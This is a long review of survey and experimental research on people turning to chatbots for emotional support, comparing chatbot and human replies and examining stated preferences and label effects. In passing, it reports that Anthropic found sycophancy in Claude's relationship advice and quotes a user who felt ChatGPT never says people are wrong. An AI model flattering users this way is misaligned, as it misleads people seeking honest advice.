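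Wording also changes the answers the same people give. When Rainie and Husser offered their 1,000 companion users three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 17% chose the one that called it somewhat like a friend or confidante. Later in the questionnaire, 31% said yes when asked directly whether they considered AI a friend. Similarly, 20% ticked loneliness in a list of eleven uses, but 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". The higher figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them and because this statement, unlike the list, had no six-month limit. The lower figure may be too low, because people may be reluctant to admit to loneliness.

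The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), the Elon unit that ran the survey, also quoted some of the users. One user in the 27% called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me", while another in the same group wrote that "the idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me".

### British figures and the people who answer surveys

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025. They asked people who use chatbots at least once a week how often they do so for "personal and emotional support". 12% said very often and 19% said occasionally, which together make the 31% in the Oxford Internet Institute's publicity. The question gave two examples of support, talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions, and the second could include choosing between two job offers. A quarter of these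 weekly users at least occasionally had "deep and meaningful conversations" with a chatbot about subjects such as religion, politics or music, and 14% used one for role-play.

The 31% figure doesn't apply to British adults as a whole, because Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website whose members sign up to take part in studies, and 93% of their sample had used a chatbot. They cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC in which 58% of people had used a chatbot and 35% used one weekly. If 31% of those weekly users turn to chatbots for support, they make up about 11% of adults, close to Pew's 10% for the United States. The true figure is probably a little higher, because some people who use chatbots less often must also turn to them for support.

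Women were more likely than men to use chatbots for support, and men were more likely to use them for role-play. Every kind of use varied with age. The odds that a weekly user turned to a chatbot for support fell by about a quarter with each additional decade of age.

The survey can't support the word "increasingly" in the title of the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). Enock and Margetts questioned people once, in a single month, so they had no earlier figure for comparison. The increase may well be real, since the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected show more companionship over time, but confirming it would require a second survey with the same questions.

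Estimates for companion chatbots vary even more. About 20% of Enock and Margetts' sample had ever used an "AI companion" (the researchers gave Replika and Character.AI as examples), and nearly a third of those had tried one only once or twice. According to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), four in five British people aged 18 to 24 have interacted with an AI companion. The age difference explains some of this fourfold gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, and many of Autonomy's respondents were probably thinking of ChatGPT.

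### When surveys ask people to choose

Elon's questionnaire has the clearest preference question in any of these surveys. Rainie and Husser asked people whether they would generally prefer talking to AI or to their friends and family. Most people (59%) chose friends and family, 27% valued both similarly, 11% chose AI and 3% didn't know.

Only people who use AI companions answered this question. If nobody else would have chosen AI, the 11% who chose it make up about 3% of adult internet users. Even among companion users who talk to AI every day, 46% preferred friends or family and 15% preferred AI.

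Answers varied most with people's social lives. Among the users whom Rainie and Husser classed as low in sociability, 23% would rather talk to AI, compared with 4% of the most sociable. Turkle could read this as a sign that chatbots draw people away from company, and Zuckerberg as a sign that people without much company are filling a gap. The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether the preference for AI or the lack of company came first. The two groups were also comparing AI with different people. When asked about "friends or family", a sociable person probably thinks of several people they like talking to, while an isolated person may think of a relative who rarely calls. Still, 43% of the least sociable users preferred friends or family, nearly twice as many as preferred AI.

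In September 2025, YouGov asked 1,039 Australians a looser question, and 17% said they would sometimes rather talk to an AI tool than go out with friends. The figure was 23% for men, 11% for women and 26% for Gen Z (people born from the late 1990s onwards). In a 2026 YouGov survey, 23% of Gen Z said they would sometimes prefer to stay at home and talk to a chatbot.

These questions do ask about preference, but "sometimes" makes them easy to agree with, since anyone who has been too tired to go out can say yes. They also combine two choices, staying in rather than going out and a chatbot rather than a friend, and a person might care only about the first. If YouGov had asked about staying in with a book, more people might well have said yes, and that wouldn't show that books are replacing friends. In the 2026 survey, three in ten Australians also said that chatbots had helped them communicate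 or connect better with other people.

The best-known comparison for teenagers comes from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families about technology. In 2025 it found that 31% thought conversations with AI were at least as satisfying as talking with friends, while 67% found them less satisfying. The survey measured satisfaction rather than preference, and a teenager could enjoy both equally and still want to spend Saturday with friends. The result is close to Elon's for adults, where 38% either preferred AI or valued both similarly. Both figures combine people who rated AI as good with those who rated it better, so a headline that doesn't separate the two groups will make chatbots look more popular than they are.

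### Where the Gen Z headline came from

Marmalade Trust's press release *One in four Gen Z would rather talk to AI* reports that in a survey of 2,000 people aged 18 to 29, a quarter said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person. The trust, a British charity that works to reduce loneliness, commissioned the survey and published the results on 4 June 2026, eleven days before the start of Loneliness Awareness Week, which it runs.

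The phrase "would rather" appears only in the release's headline. The body reports that 25% say talking to a chatbot feels easier than talking to a real person. People can find a chatbot easier and still prefer a person. The imaginary person in the earlier model found the chatbot much easier than ringing a friend, but still preferred the friend at lunchtime. Many of the young people in the survey find ordinary conversation hard, so a chatbot may not need to be very easy to talk to for them to call it easier. Small talk with someone they don't know well intimidates 42% of them, and 27% are anxious about phone calls.

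Another result in the release comes closer to measuring preference. Asked about feeling lonely, 14% said they would turn to an AI or a virtual assistant, though not necessarily first. About 18% said conversations with AI make them feel less lonely.

Two days later, The Independent's *I would rush home to speak to ChatGPT* (2026) repeated "would rather" in its headline and first sentence. It also reported that more than two-thirds of young people would cancel plans to spend time online. In the release, the figure is 65%, slightly less than two-thirds, and refers to people who had at times done so. The article's most useful part is an interview with a 22-year-old civil servant who used to hurry home after an outing to ask ChatGPT whether her feelings about it were correct. She came to think that ChatGPT never tells people they are wrong.

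For OnSide's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England between 26 August and 12 September 2025. According to OnSide, 39% had turned to chatbots for advice, company or support, but only 6% trusted AI more than a real person. OnSide is a charity that builds and supports youth centres, and it argues that young people need more places to meet.

The journalist Harrison Dupré wrote in Futurism that a "shockingly large proportion" of British teenagers would rather talk to a chatbot than to a person, citing the nearly 20% who turned to chatbots because it was easier than talking to a real person. But this was one of several reasons young people could give for using AI instead of asking somebody. The Independent listed the others: 51% said it was quicker, 35% said fun, 9% felt embarrassed or awkward talking to an adult, and 6% had no one else to talk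 to.

These percentages can't be shares of all the young people in the survey, because 51% is more than the 39% who had used chatbots in this way. If they are shares of that 39%, about 7% of young people in England have used a chatbot because it was easier than talking to someone.

The teenagers OnSide surveyed also gave different reasons from the adults with mental-health problems in Varadarajan and colleagues' study, most of whom did not want to be a burden. Speed mattered far more to the teenagers than embarrassment. "Advice" probably included many everyday questions, such as what to wear or how to revise, and asking a parent about those is slow but not embarrassing.

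Both charities want young people to have more face-to-face contact, and a startling number helps them make that case. That doesn't make their data wrong, but their releases are a poor place to learn what respondents were asked.

### Whether people think chatbots have changed their relationships

Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether using chatbots helps or hurts their "relationships with other people". Most (72%) said neither. Slightly more said it hurts (15%) than helps (13%), but the difference is too small to mean much. More people thought chatbots made them happier (16%) than less happy (9%), but about three-quarters saw no effect.

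A smaller survey by the polling company Verasight had more negative results. *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) reports how 504 American adults answered the question "How has interacting with AI chatbot affected your sense of social connection?" on 11 May 2026. Of all respondents, 47% reported no change, 16% said it was worse, 10% said it was better, and 26% had never interacted with a chatbot. Among those who had, 64% reported no change, 22% said worse and 14% said better.

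The sample is small, so the true gap between "worse" and "better" could be anywhere from about one to eleven points. The question is also vaguer than Pew's. Someone whose friendships are unchanged may still feel less connected because colleagues now ask ChatGPT things they used to ask each other. The share of people with no chatbot experience also depends on wording. 26% of Verasight's respondents had never interacted with a chatbot, while 51% of Pew's said they don't use one, which can include people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up.

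People are more pessimistic about what chatbots do to others. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. In it, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt lonely people who use them for support, 19% said they do more to help, 14% said neither and 27% weren't sure. Adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, were the most negative, with 49% saying chatbots hurt and 23% saying they help. Asian Americans were the exception, with more saying chatbots help (37%) than hurt (25%).

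This 39% isn't directly comparable with the 15% of users who said chatbots hurt their own relationships. The 15% comes from chatbot users, most of whom want help with work or information, while the 39% is a judgement by the whole public about lonely people. Both could be accurate if chatbots have little effect on most users but harm some lonely ones. Psychologists do find that people expect media to affect others more than themselves, which may explain part of the gap. Respondents also can't easily judge the effect on themselves, since they can't know how their friendships would have gone without ChatGPT.

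### The missing comparison with social media and forums

Neither Elon's 80-question questionnaire nor the questions Pew published from its February survey include social media or a forum as the alternative to a chatbot. The human alternative is nearly always "friends", "family" or "a real person". We can't infer much from a preference for friends over chatbots about people who would otherwise have asked strangers on Reddit.

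The closest thing to a direct comparison is a question about trust. Enock and Margetts asked British adults how much they trusted six kinds of source for information on six topics, including elections and health. Each person rated two topics, so roughly 670 people answered about personal relationships. Of these, 90% trusted friends and family at least somewhat, 78% trusted experts, 48% online search, 38% chatbots, 30% newspapers and television, and 18% social media. More people also trusted chatbots than social media on the other five topics.

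British adults are about twice as likely to trust a chatbot about relationships as to trust social media. This indirectly supports the idea that chatbots could draw people away from asking other people online. But "social media" includes both a cousin's post and a stranger's video about narcissists, and people who distrust it in general may still trust the regulars on a small forum for divorced parents. People also talk to others for reasons other than getting information they trust, and those who post about a bereavement, for example, are rarely looking for facts.

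Enock and Margetts add that people may choose a source they trust enough and can reach immediately over one they trust more. That would explain why 90% trust their friends about relationships, yet many of them still ask ChatGPT.

Marmalade Trust's survey covered social media and AI separately. Of its young respondents, 48% said social media makes them lonelier and 30% said it helps them connect, while 18% said talking to AI makes them less lonely. These figures aren't directly comparable, because nearly everyone in that age group uses social media and far fewer talk to AI when they are lonely.

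A better survey would ask about a particular occasion, such as the last time something was troubling the respondent. It could ask whether they first turned to a friend, a group chat, a forum, a chatbot or nobody, and then ask those who chose the chatbot what they would have done if it had been unavailable. People's memories would be imperfect, but their answers would begin to show whether chatbots replace other conversations or add to them.

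## How readers rate written replies from chatbots and from people

Surveys ask people to imagine talking to a chatbot or a person, but researchers can also show people what each one wrote. In the design closest to a forum, raters compare a human's and a chatbot's replies to a real post without being told who wrote which. They usually prefer the chatbot's reply. But they are rating how good a single message seems to them, and the person who wrote the post is rarely among the raters.

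### Doctors on Reddit

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) made this design famous within months of ChatGPT's release with *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit community where anyone can post a medical question and moderators check the credentials of the professionals who answer. A verified doctor had answered each question in October 2022, before ChatGPT was available. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT that December and removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from its answers. They then showed both answers in random order to health professionals, with three judging each pair.

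Raters preferred ChatGPT's answer to the doctor's 78.6% of the time. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors', and found 45.1% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. One question came from someone who had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor replied in three sentences, saying that the person would probably be fine, should flush the eye and could call Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident and explained at length how to rinse the eye. All three raters who compared these replies preferred ChatGPT's.

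ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, so the raters may have mistaken length for care. Ayers and colleagues checked this by looking at the longest quarter of the doctors' answers, where the raters preferred ChatGPT only 62% of the time. But an answer needed little more than 60 words to be in that quarter, so the check still compared short answers with long ones.

The choice of raters was another weakness. All of them had coauthored the paper, and they may often have guessed which answer was ChatGPT's. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a later comparison of replies to questions about drug treatment, three evaluators recognised ChatGPT's replies in 209 of 210 cases. Ayers' raters also hadn't asked the questions themselves. A professional may value a thorough answer more than the person who asked because they are afraid of going blind.

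Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, partly fixed this. Using 65 of the same questions, they asked 1,454 American adults to each imagine being the patient and rate one reply. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors' replies averaged 2.60, a standardised effect of 0.56. Research assistants who didn't know that AI was involved also coded the wording. ChatGPT's replies did more to acknowledge feelings and encourage the patient to follow up, but the biggest difference was that the doctors seemed rushed.

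Ruben and colleagues warn that volunteers answering anonymous strangers are probably a poor guide to how doctors treat their own patients. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the doctors outperformed ChatGPT, even though their typical reply was less than half as long. The warning matters a lot to a hospital considering a chatbot, but less to a comparison with forums, where busy volunteers write the replies. Newer models seem to have kept their lead over such volunteers. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, compared replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with those of Reddit users tagged as physicians. The physicians received more negative ratings on nine of the ten criteria and did about as well as the models on the tenth, giving references.

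### Comfort and relationship advice

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared replies from humans and three language models to 101 Reddit posts by people looking for support. The human replies, written by freelancers with a background in psychology, averaged 234 words. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were equally long, and the other two models' replies were shorter. Independent raters still found the models' replies more empathic, by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations, so length can't be the whole explanation.

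*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* combined the results of several such studies. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 of its comparisons favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a chatbot's reply would be rated higher than a person's about 65 times in 100. The people who wrote replies for this research included doctors, trained crisis responders and strangers recruited online. None of the studies described here used replies from a person's own friends.

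*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants rated relationship advice. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half, all addressed to an imaginary friend facing a break-up, for instance after twenty years together or because a partner had cheated. In the first experiment, 641 participants gave GPT-4's advice an average of 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58. In the second, with 500 participants, the averages were 4.05 and 3.46. Readers also thought GPT-4's texts recognised the friend's feelings better and showed more concern, but they did not rate GPT-4's texts higher on whether the author seemed to have been through something similar.

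The texts weren't typical of what people or GPT-4 write. Festor and colleagues chose the 50 human texts and 50 GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had found most human, from a set whose writers had been told to sound human. The task also left little room for the sycophancy Anthropic found in Claude's relationship advice, because the writers received a few neutral facts rather than one side of a quarrel. Raters who see only a warm, sensible text also may not be able to tell whether it is fair to the absent partner.

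### What the chatbots' replies lacked

Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They gave three language models 24,114 posts from 55 Reddit mental health communities and compared the models' replies with 138,758 replies from members. Software, rather than readers, scored the language. GPT-4 Turbo's replies scored 19% higher than the members' for empathy and 62% higher for emotional support. They were also harder to read, requiring about 11 years of schooling compared with 7 for the members' replies.

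The AI's replies mostly lacked personal experience. They used "I" and similar words 70% less often than members' replies did, and "we" and "us" 71% less often. When someone asked about experiences with the antidepressant Lexapro, one member said it hadn't worked for them and another said it had stopped their hot flashes. When posters asked for experiences, the AI's replies typically included a disclaimer that it had none and a list of benefits and side effects. Members tended to take a side and explain why. They also asked the poster questions, and the poster often came back to thank them.

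The models' replies were also very similar to one another. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most followed a template: restate the problem, tell the person that their feelings make sense, then alternate advice and information with more reassurance. In their second study, which used 1,000 posts, between 60% and 83% of replies followed the template, depending on the model, compared with only 6% of Reddit users' replies. In the same study, 68% of the Reddit users' replies included something about the writer's own life, while none of the models' replies in the first study did.

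A rater who sees only one reply can't tell whether a chatbot keeps using the same template. Being told that your feelings are understandable may be comforting at first but grating after twenty nights. This could explain why raters like chatbots' replies so much even though most of the users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues had received generic ones.

A clinical psychologist on Saha's team also rated 100 of the AI replies. They scored 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 1.82 for emotional attunement and 2.64 for how well they responded to the poster's situation. These low scores contrast sharply with the software's, which suggests that counting supportive words is easier than recognising understanding. But the psychologist didn't rate any of the members' replies, which might have scored badly too. The models are also old by now, and the researchers gave them no instructions about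 how to reply. Even one sentence asking for a shorter, more personal answer might have changed the results.

### When readers know who wrote the reply

Unlike blind raters, people who open ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine. The label effect is the change in ratings when readers are told that an AI, or a person, wrote a message. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, measured it in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Half were told that an AI was writing it, and half that another participant was. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, so differences in the ratings came from who participants believed had written them.

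In Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025), participants rated replies as 0.34 standard deviations more empathic when the replies were presented as written by a person rather than by AI. Dora Zhao's *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (2025) repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model and found a difference of 0.47. Both groups in the replication rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so people still liked the replies when they thought a machine had written them.

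The label's effect depends on the kind of empathy. Psychologists distinguish understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to emphasise one of these at a time. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label made almost no difference when the model emphasised understanding. When it emphasised sharing or caring, people rated the reply higher if they thought a person had written it. A chatbot can correctly identify that someone is ashamed, but they have good reason not to believe it if it says its heart aches for them.

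Even a suspicion of AI can lower ratings. When participants thought that a human reply had been written with AI's help, they found it less empathic. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* similarly found that readers rated advice labelled as coming from a human with AI 0.26 standard deviations less empathic than advice labelled as human, almost the same reduction as for AI alone (0.27). Forum replies could lose some of their value if members start to suspect that they come from ChatGPT, even when a person wrote every word.

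*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that empathy normally tells us how close someone is to us and whether they will stand by us later. A friend who listens for an hour at midnight is probably also willing to help next month. A chatbot gives up nothing by listening for an hour, so its listening tells the user very little about the future. If this explanation is right, the label should matter more when the alternative is a friend than when it is an anonymous Reddit user. But Rubin's participants still preferred a human reply even though they thought it came from a stranger they would never meet, so expecting future help can't be the only reason.

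Rubin's studies don't show whether chatbots or people write better replies, because the replies labelled as human were as polished as the rest. To find out which does better when readers know the truth, researchers have to vary both the author and the label. Ruben and colleagues did this with the replies from r/AskDocs. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

| Actual author | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
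|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

When the replies are labeled honestly, ChatGPT still leads by 3.30 to 2.58. The label changes ratings by about a third of a point at most, compared with about a whole point for the text. Festor and colleagues also varied the labels. In their first experiment the label had no clear effect, but the researchers had to exclude 288 of the original 931 participants, who couldn't correctly recall what they had been told. The second experiment repeated the label on every page, with an icon of a person or a robot. Readers then rated advice labeled as human about 0.3 points higher for quality, roughly half the advantage GPT-4 gained from its text.

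The raters in both of these projects judged replies to somebody else. Yin, Jia and Wakslak had participants describe their own difficulties and rate how heard they felt by the reply. Participants again rated AI replies higher overall, but they rated AI and human replies equally when the replies were accurately labeled as AI or human, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. This is only one study, and its AI was an early version of Bing Chat, but it comes closer than the others to the situation of someone who has just written about their own problem.

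Rubin and colleagues also offered participants a choice between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one. Many chose to wait, because they expected a person to understand them better, care more and leave them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a person. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the research, reports that a few would wait up to two years.

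A two-year wait is better evidence of how strongly people feel than of what they would do on a bad night. But the preference for people also appears outside questions about waiting. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same combination in its title.

### One reply and a whole thread

Rating studies usually compare one human reply with one from a chatbot. The communities that Saha and colleagues studied averaged nearly six replies per post, so a poster can ignore the dull ones and keep the best. We can estimate roughly how much this helps. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, differences between texts accounted for about 19% of the variation in quality ratings, while much of the rest came from differences between readers. The spread between texts was therefore about √0.19, or 0.44, of the overall standard deviation. If the quality of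 replies follows a bell curve, the best of six is on average 1.27 times that spread above the mean:

advantage of the best of six = 1.27 × 0.44 = 0.56 standard deviations

The chatbot's average advantage in the meta-analysis was 0.54, so the best reply in a thread of six may be about as good as a typical chatbot reply. This is only a rough guide, because advice on an imaginary break-up isn't a random sample of Reddit. The worst of the six would be as far below average as the best is above it, and a poster in distress can't easily ignore an unkind reply. In Ayers and colleagues' study, raters found 27% of the doctors' answers less than acceptable, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's. The study sampled only questions that a doctor had answered, so its results don't cover people who posted and got no reply.

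Rating each reply on its own also leaves out the rest of the conversation. Ruben and colleagues excluded doctors' replies that asked the patient for more information, because those implied a longer conversation. This made the experiment cleaner, but asking how long a lump has been there may be the most useful reply a doctor can give. Rating single replies affects the assessment of chatbots too, since a user can correct a bad answer or ask for a simpler one.

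A thread also shows where people disagree. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares a chatbot's empathy to the wisdom of crowds, where the average of many guesses is more accurate than most of the individual guesses. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he says averaging "wears off the sharp edges" of individual replies. Averaging is useful for guessing a cow's weight, but someone deciding whether to forgive a partner who cheated may learn more from two people who made opposite choices and can explain how it turned out. Festor's participants each read five pieces of advice, but they rated them separately and never saw one adviser answer another.

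A chatbot could make up such a story. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, people told a story of their own and then read one from another person or from ChatGPT. When ChatGPT wrote a new story to match theirs, they empathised with it more than with the real one, by 0.47 standard deviations. Once they knew who had written each story, there was no significant difference. But for someone wondering whether they will get through a divorce, only a true story is evidence that another person did.

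Some of what people want from a forum isn't in the text of the replies. A regular on a bereavement forum may remember a member's post from last year and ask how the anniversary went. The question would mean less from a newcomer, and a rater who didn't know the history couldn't tell why it mattered. In the earlier version of Rubin's research, people were willing to wait about as long for a human who would only read about their experience as for one who would write back.

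## Whom people choose to talk to, and how they rate the conversation

People who like a chatbot's reply might still rather ask a person. Two research teams offered people a choice between a human and an AI and got opposite results. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found that participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that 63% to 76% of participants chose an AI. Both teams told participants truthfully which was which, so the label effect applied in both studies and can't by itself explain the difference.

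### Choosing who writes a reply

Wenger and colleagues showed participants two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants read about a misfortune, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and imagined it happening to them. They then picked a deck and received a sympathetic message, written by a research assistant if they picked the human deck and by ChatGPT if they picked the AI deck. Over 20 rounds, participants in the first experiment picked the human deck 57.1% of the time. Of these participants, 61% mostly picked the human deck, 25% mostly picked the AI deck, and the rest split their choices evenly.

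Participants also rated each message after reading it. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI's messages 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale, yet chose the human deck more often. The human messages in those experiments came from undergraduates, so the third experiment used better ones, some written by trained crisis responders. The rating gap shrank to about 0.2 points, and the share of human choices rose to 62.1%.

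In the fourth experiment, 148 people described six personal experiences and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They then received replies to up to two of these. People chose a human 58.4% of the time, but again rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.26 points for both empathy and feeling heard. The ratings comparison includes only the 119 people who had chosen each source at least once and came back to rate the replies, so it leaves out anyone who always chose a human. Those people might have liked the AI's replies least.

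One theory is that people value human empathy because it takes effort. Wenger and colleagues found that participants did rate messages higher when they thought the writer had tried hard, but they thought the AI had tried harder than the humans. They may have been answering as if a person had written the AI's text, since it's hard to say what effort would mean for a chatbot.

### Choosing whom to talk to

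Shi and colleagues asked people to describe a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and told them they would soon discuss it by text. They could say whether they would rather talk to an AI or to another participant. The share who preferred the AI was 75.5% in the first experiment, 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third, which ended in April 2026. The decline may not mean that people became less interested in talking to AI, because the researchers changed the recruitment site and the order of the questions after the first experiment, and changed the chatbot from ChatGPT to Claude after the second.

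Participants also used seven-point scales to rate what they expected from each partner. In the second and third experiments they did this before choosing, so that they wouldn't adjust their ratings to justify a choice. On average, they expected 0.79 points more emotional support from a person than from an AI, but also 1.32 points more judgement. They expected equally good advice from both. They thought the AI would be more confidential, although companies normally keep records of chatbot conversations.

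The averages combine two groups with very different expectations. People who chose the AI expected it to give almost as much support as a person would, and to judge them much less (a difference of 1.93 points). People who chose a person expected 2.24 points more support than from the AI, and no more judgement.

Fear of judgement also matters outside the laboratory. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 53% said worry about being judged or misunderstood was a reason for not going to a person.

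### Why the two teams got opposite answers

Shi and colleagues suggest that people think more about being judged when they expect a conversation than when they expect a single message. This would explain the results of Wenger's first three experiments, where participants had nothing to be embarrassed about because the misfortunes were imaginary and the humans had written their messages in advance. In a live chat, people have to tell a stranger something personal and then deal with the reply.

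Wenger's fourth experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants described their own lives, knew that someone would read it, and still mostly chose a human. If Shi and colleagues are right, people must mind talking to a stranger much more than having a stranger read about them.

Another difference is that Wenger's participants received replies from the source they picked, while Shi's participants only said which partner they would pick if it were up to them, and the researchers then assigned partners at random. Shi's participants did expect a real conversation, so their answers are more informative than ordinary survey responses. Wenger's participants chose up to 20 times and could try both decks out of curiosity. That would pull the results towards an even split, but it couldn't turn a preference for AI into a preference for humans.

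The choice may also depend on who the human is. In Shi's first three experiments, the alternative to the AI was a stranger. In the team's month-long study, participants could pick one or more options for talking about personal issues: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference. At the start, 82.1% picked at least one of the human options and 25.4% picked the chatbot. Shi and colleagues think those who picked a human may have had friends or a therapist in mind. Similarly, in the Elon survey of companion users, far more preferred friends and family to AI than the reverse.

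But the humans in Wenger's study were strangers too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may have seen the word "HUMAN" on a deck and thought of people in general rather than a student paid to write messages. Neither study offered the same people both a message and a conversation, or both a stranger and a friend, so they can't separate these explanations.

A stranger can be at least as good a choice to confide in as a friend. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, a short account of Wenger's research, describes a hypothetical academic whose paper has just been rejected. The academic is embarrassed to tell colleagues after praising the paper to them, and thinks friends outside academia wouldn't understand. The academic turns to ChatGPT, but another academic they had never met might have suited them just as well.

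*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by researchers including Inzlicht from Wenger's team and Amit Goldenberg from Shi's, concludes that people still prefer human empathy. That seems right for written replies and for empathy from someone close, but Shi's experiments suggest that it often isn't true of a live conversation with a stranger.

### What people thought of the conversation

After participants chose whom they wanted to talk to, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned them to talk for five minutes with either an AI or another participant, and told them which. The human listeners and the AI received the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. The final analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience. About 45% of them did not get the partner they wanted.

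Among people who had chosen to talk to the AI, those who got it were much happier with the conversation than those who got a person. On seven-point scales, they rated their enjoyment 1.09 points higher, their satisfaction 1.22 points higher and their wish to continue 1.15 points higher. They also found their partner more empathetic.

People who had wanted to talk to a human stranger but got the AI rated the conversation about the same as people who had talked to a person on three of the four measures. On the fourth, satisfaction, they scored a little higher, by 0.44 points compared with people who had wanted the AI but got a person, and by 0.52 points compared with people who had wanted a person and got one. The 0.52-point difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two experiments. The claim in the paper's title, that AI support is better "only when chosen",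 slightly overstates the result, because these people had not chosen the AI.

People who talked to a human rated the conversation about the same whether or not they had wanted a human partner, so getting what they asked for probably doesn't explain the ratings from people who chose the AI and got it. It seems more likely that they already liked talking to chatbots. The researchers randomised the partner but couldn't randomise people's tastes. They also had a language model rate the AI's messages for empathy, and the scores didn't differ between messages to people who had wanted the AI and messages to those who hadn't.

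The human listeners had signed up for a study that paid $3.40 and happened to get the listener's role. Their messages averaged 15 words, compared with 57 for the AI, and few people could type at the AI's pace during a five-minute chat. Participants also wrote longer messages to the AI than to the human listeners (29 words versus 21).

Conversations with people also failed more often. Shi and colleagues excluded participants whose partner dropped out, who had technical trouble, or who were in a chat where one side sent fewer than three messages. By their counts, this removed about 23% of the people in human conversations and 11% of those talking to the AI. The ratings therefore describe human conversations that worked. Adding back the excluded participants who had talked with their assigned partner changed the results little.

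In a different kind of conversation, people felt less close to their partner and wrote shorter answers when they believed the partner was an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German students exchanged answers to questions with a partner for 15 minutes. The deeper version of the exchange used increasingly personal questions, which usually help strangers feel close. The researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand, from either real students or a language model playing invented ones. When participants believed they were talking to a person, the AI's answers to the personal questions made them feel closer than the real students' answers did, apparently because the AI revealed more about its characters' made-up lives.

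The difference may come from the purpose of each conversation. Someone who wants to get to know another student has little reason to write at length to a chatbot, but someone who wants to describe a bad week may find one easy to write to. Shi's participants may also have matched the short messages they got from human listeners.

### Strangers were less judgemental than people expected

After the chat, Shi's participants rated their partner on the same questions they had answered beforehand. Those who had talked to a person found that person 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, a change nearly as large as the original gap of 1.32 points between humans and AI. The AI was also less judgemental than expected, by 0.52 points, so participants still rated it roughly 0.6 points less judgemental than humans.

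Human listeners did less well on emotional support. Overall, they gave about as much as people had expected, but those who had wanted a person received 0.69 points less than they had hoped for. The AI gave 1.07 points more than people had expected. After the chat, even those who had wanted a person rated the AI's support as highly as people who had chosen the AI had expected to beforehand.

Strangers were therefore easier to talk to than some people feared, though often less comforting than those who wanted to talk to them had hoped. Someone who always picks the chatbot for fear of being judged doesn't get the chance to find out that talking to a person can be easier than they expect.

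### How one conversation affects the next choice

Shi and colleagues then asked participants whom they would like to talk to the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had just talked to a human stranger. This path dependence held whether participants had first wanted to talk to the AI or to a person.

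We can use the sizes of the groups to work out how many people in each had originally chosen the AI:

| Partner they were given | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

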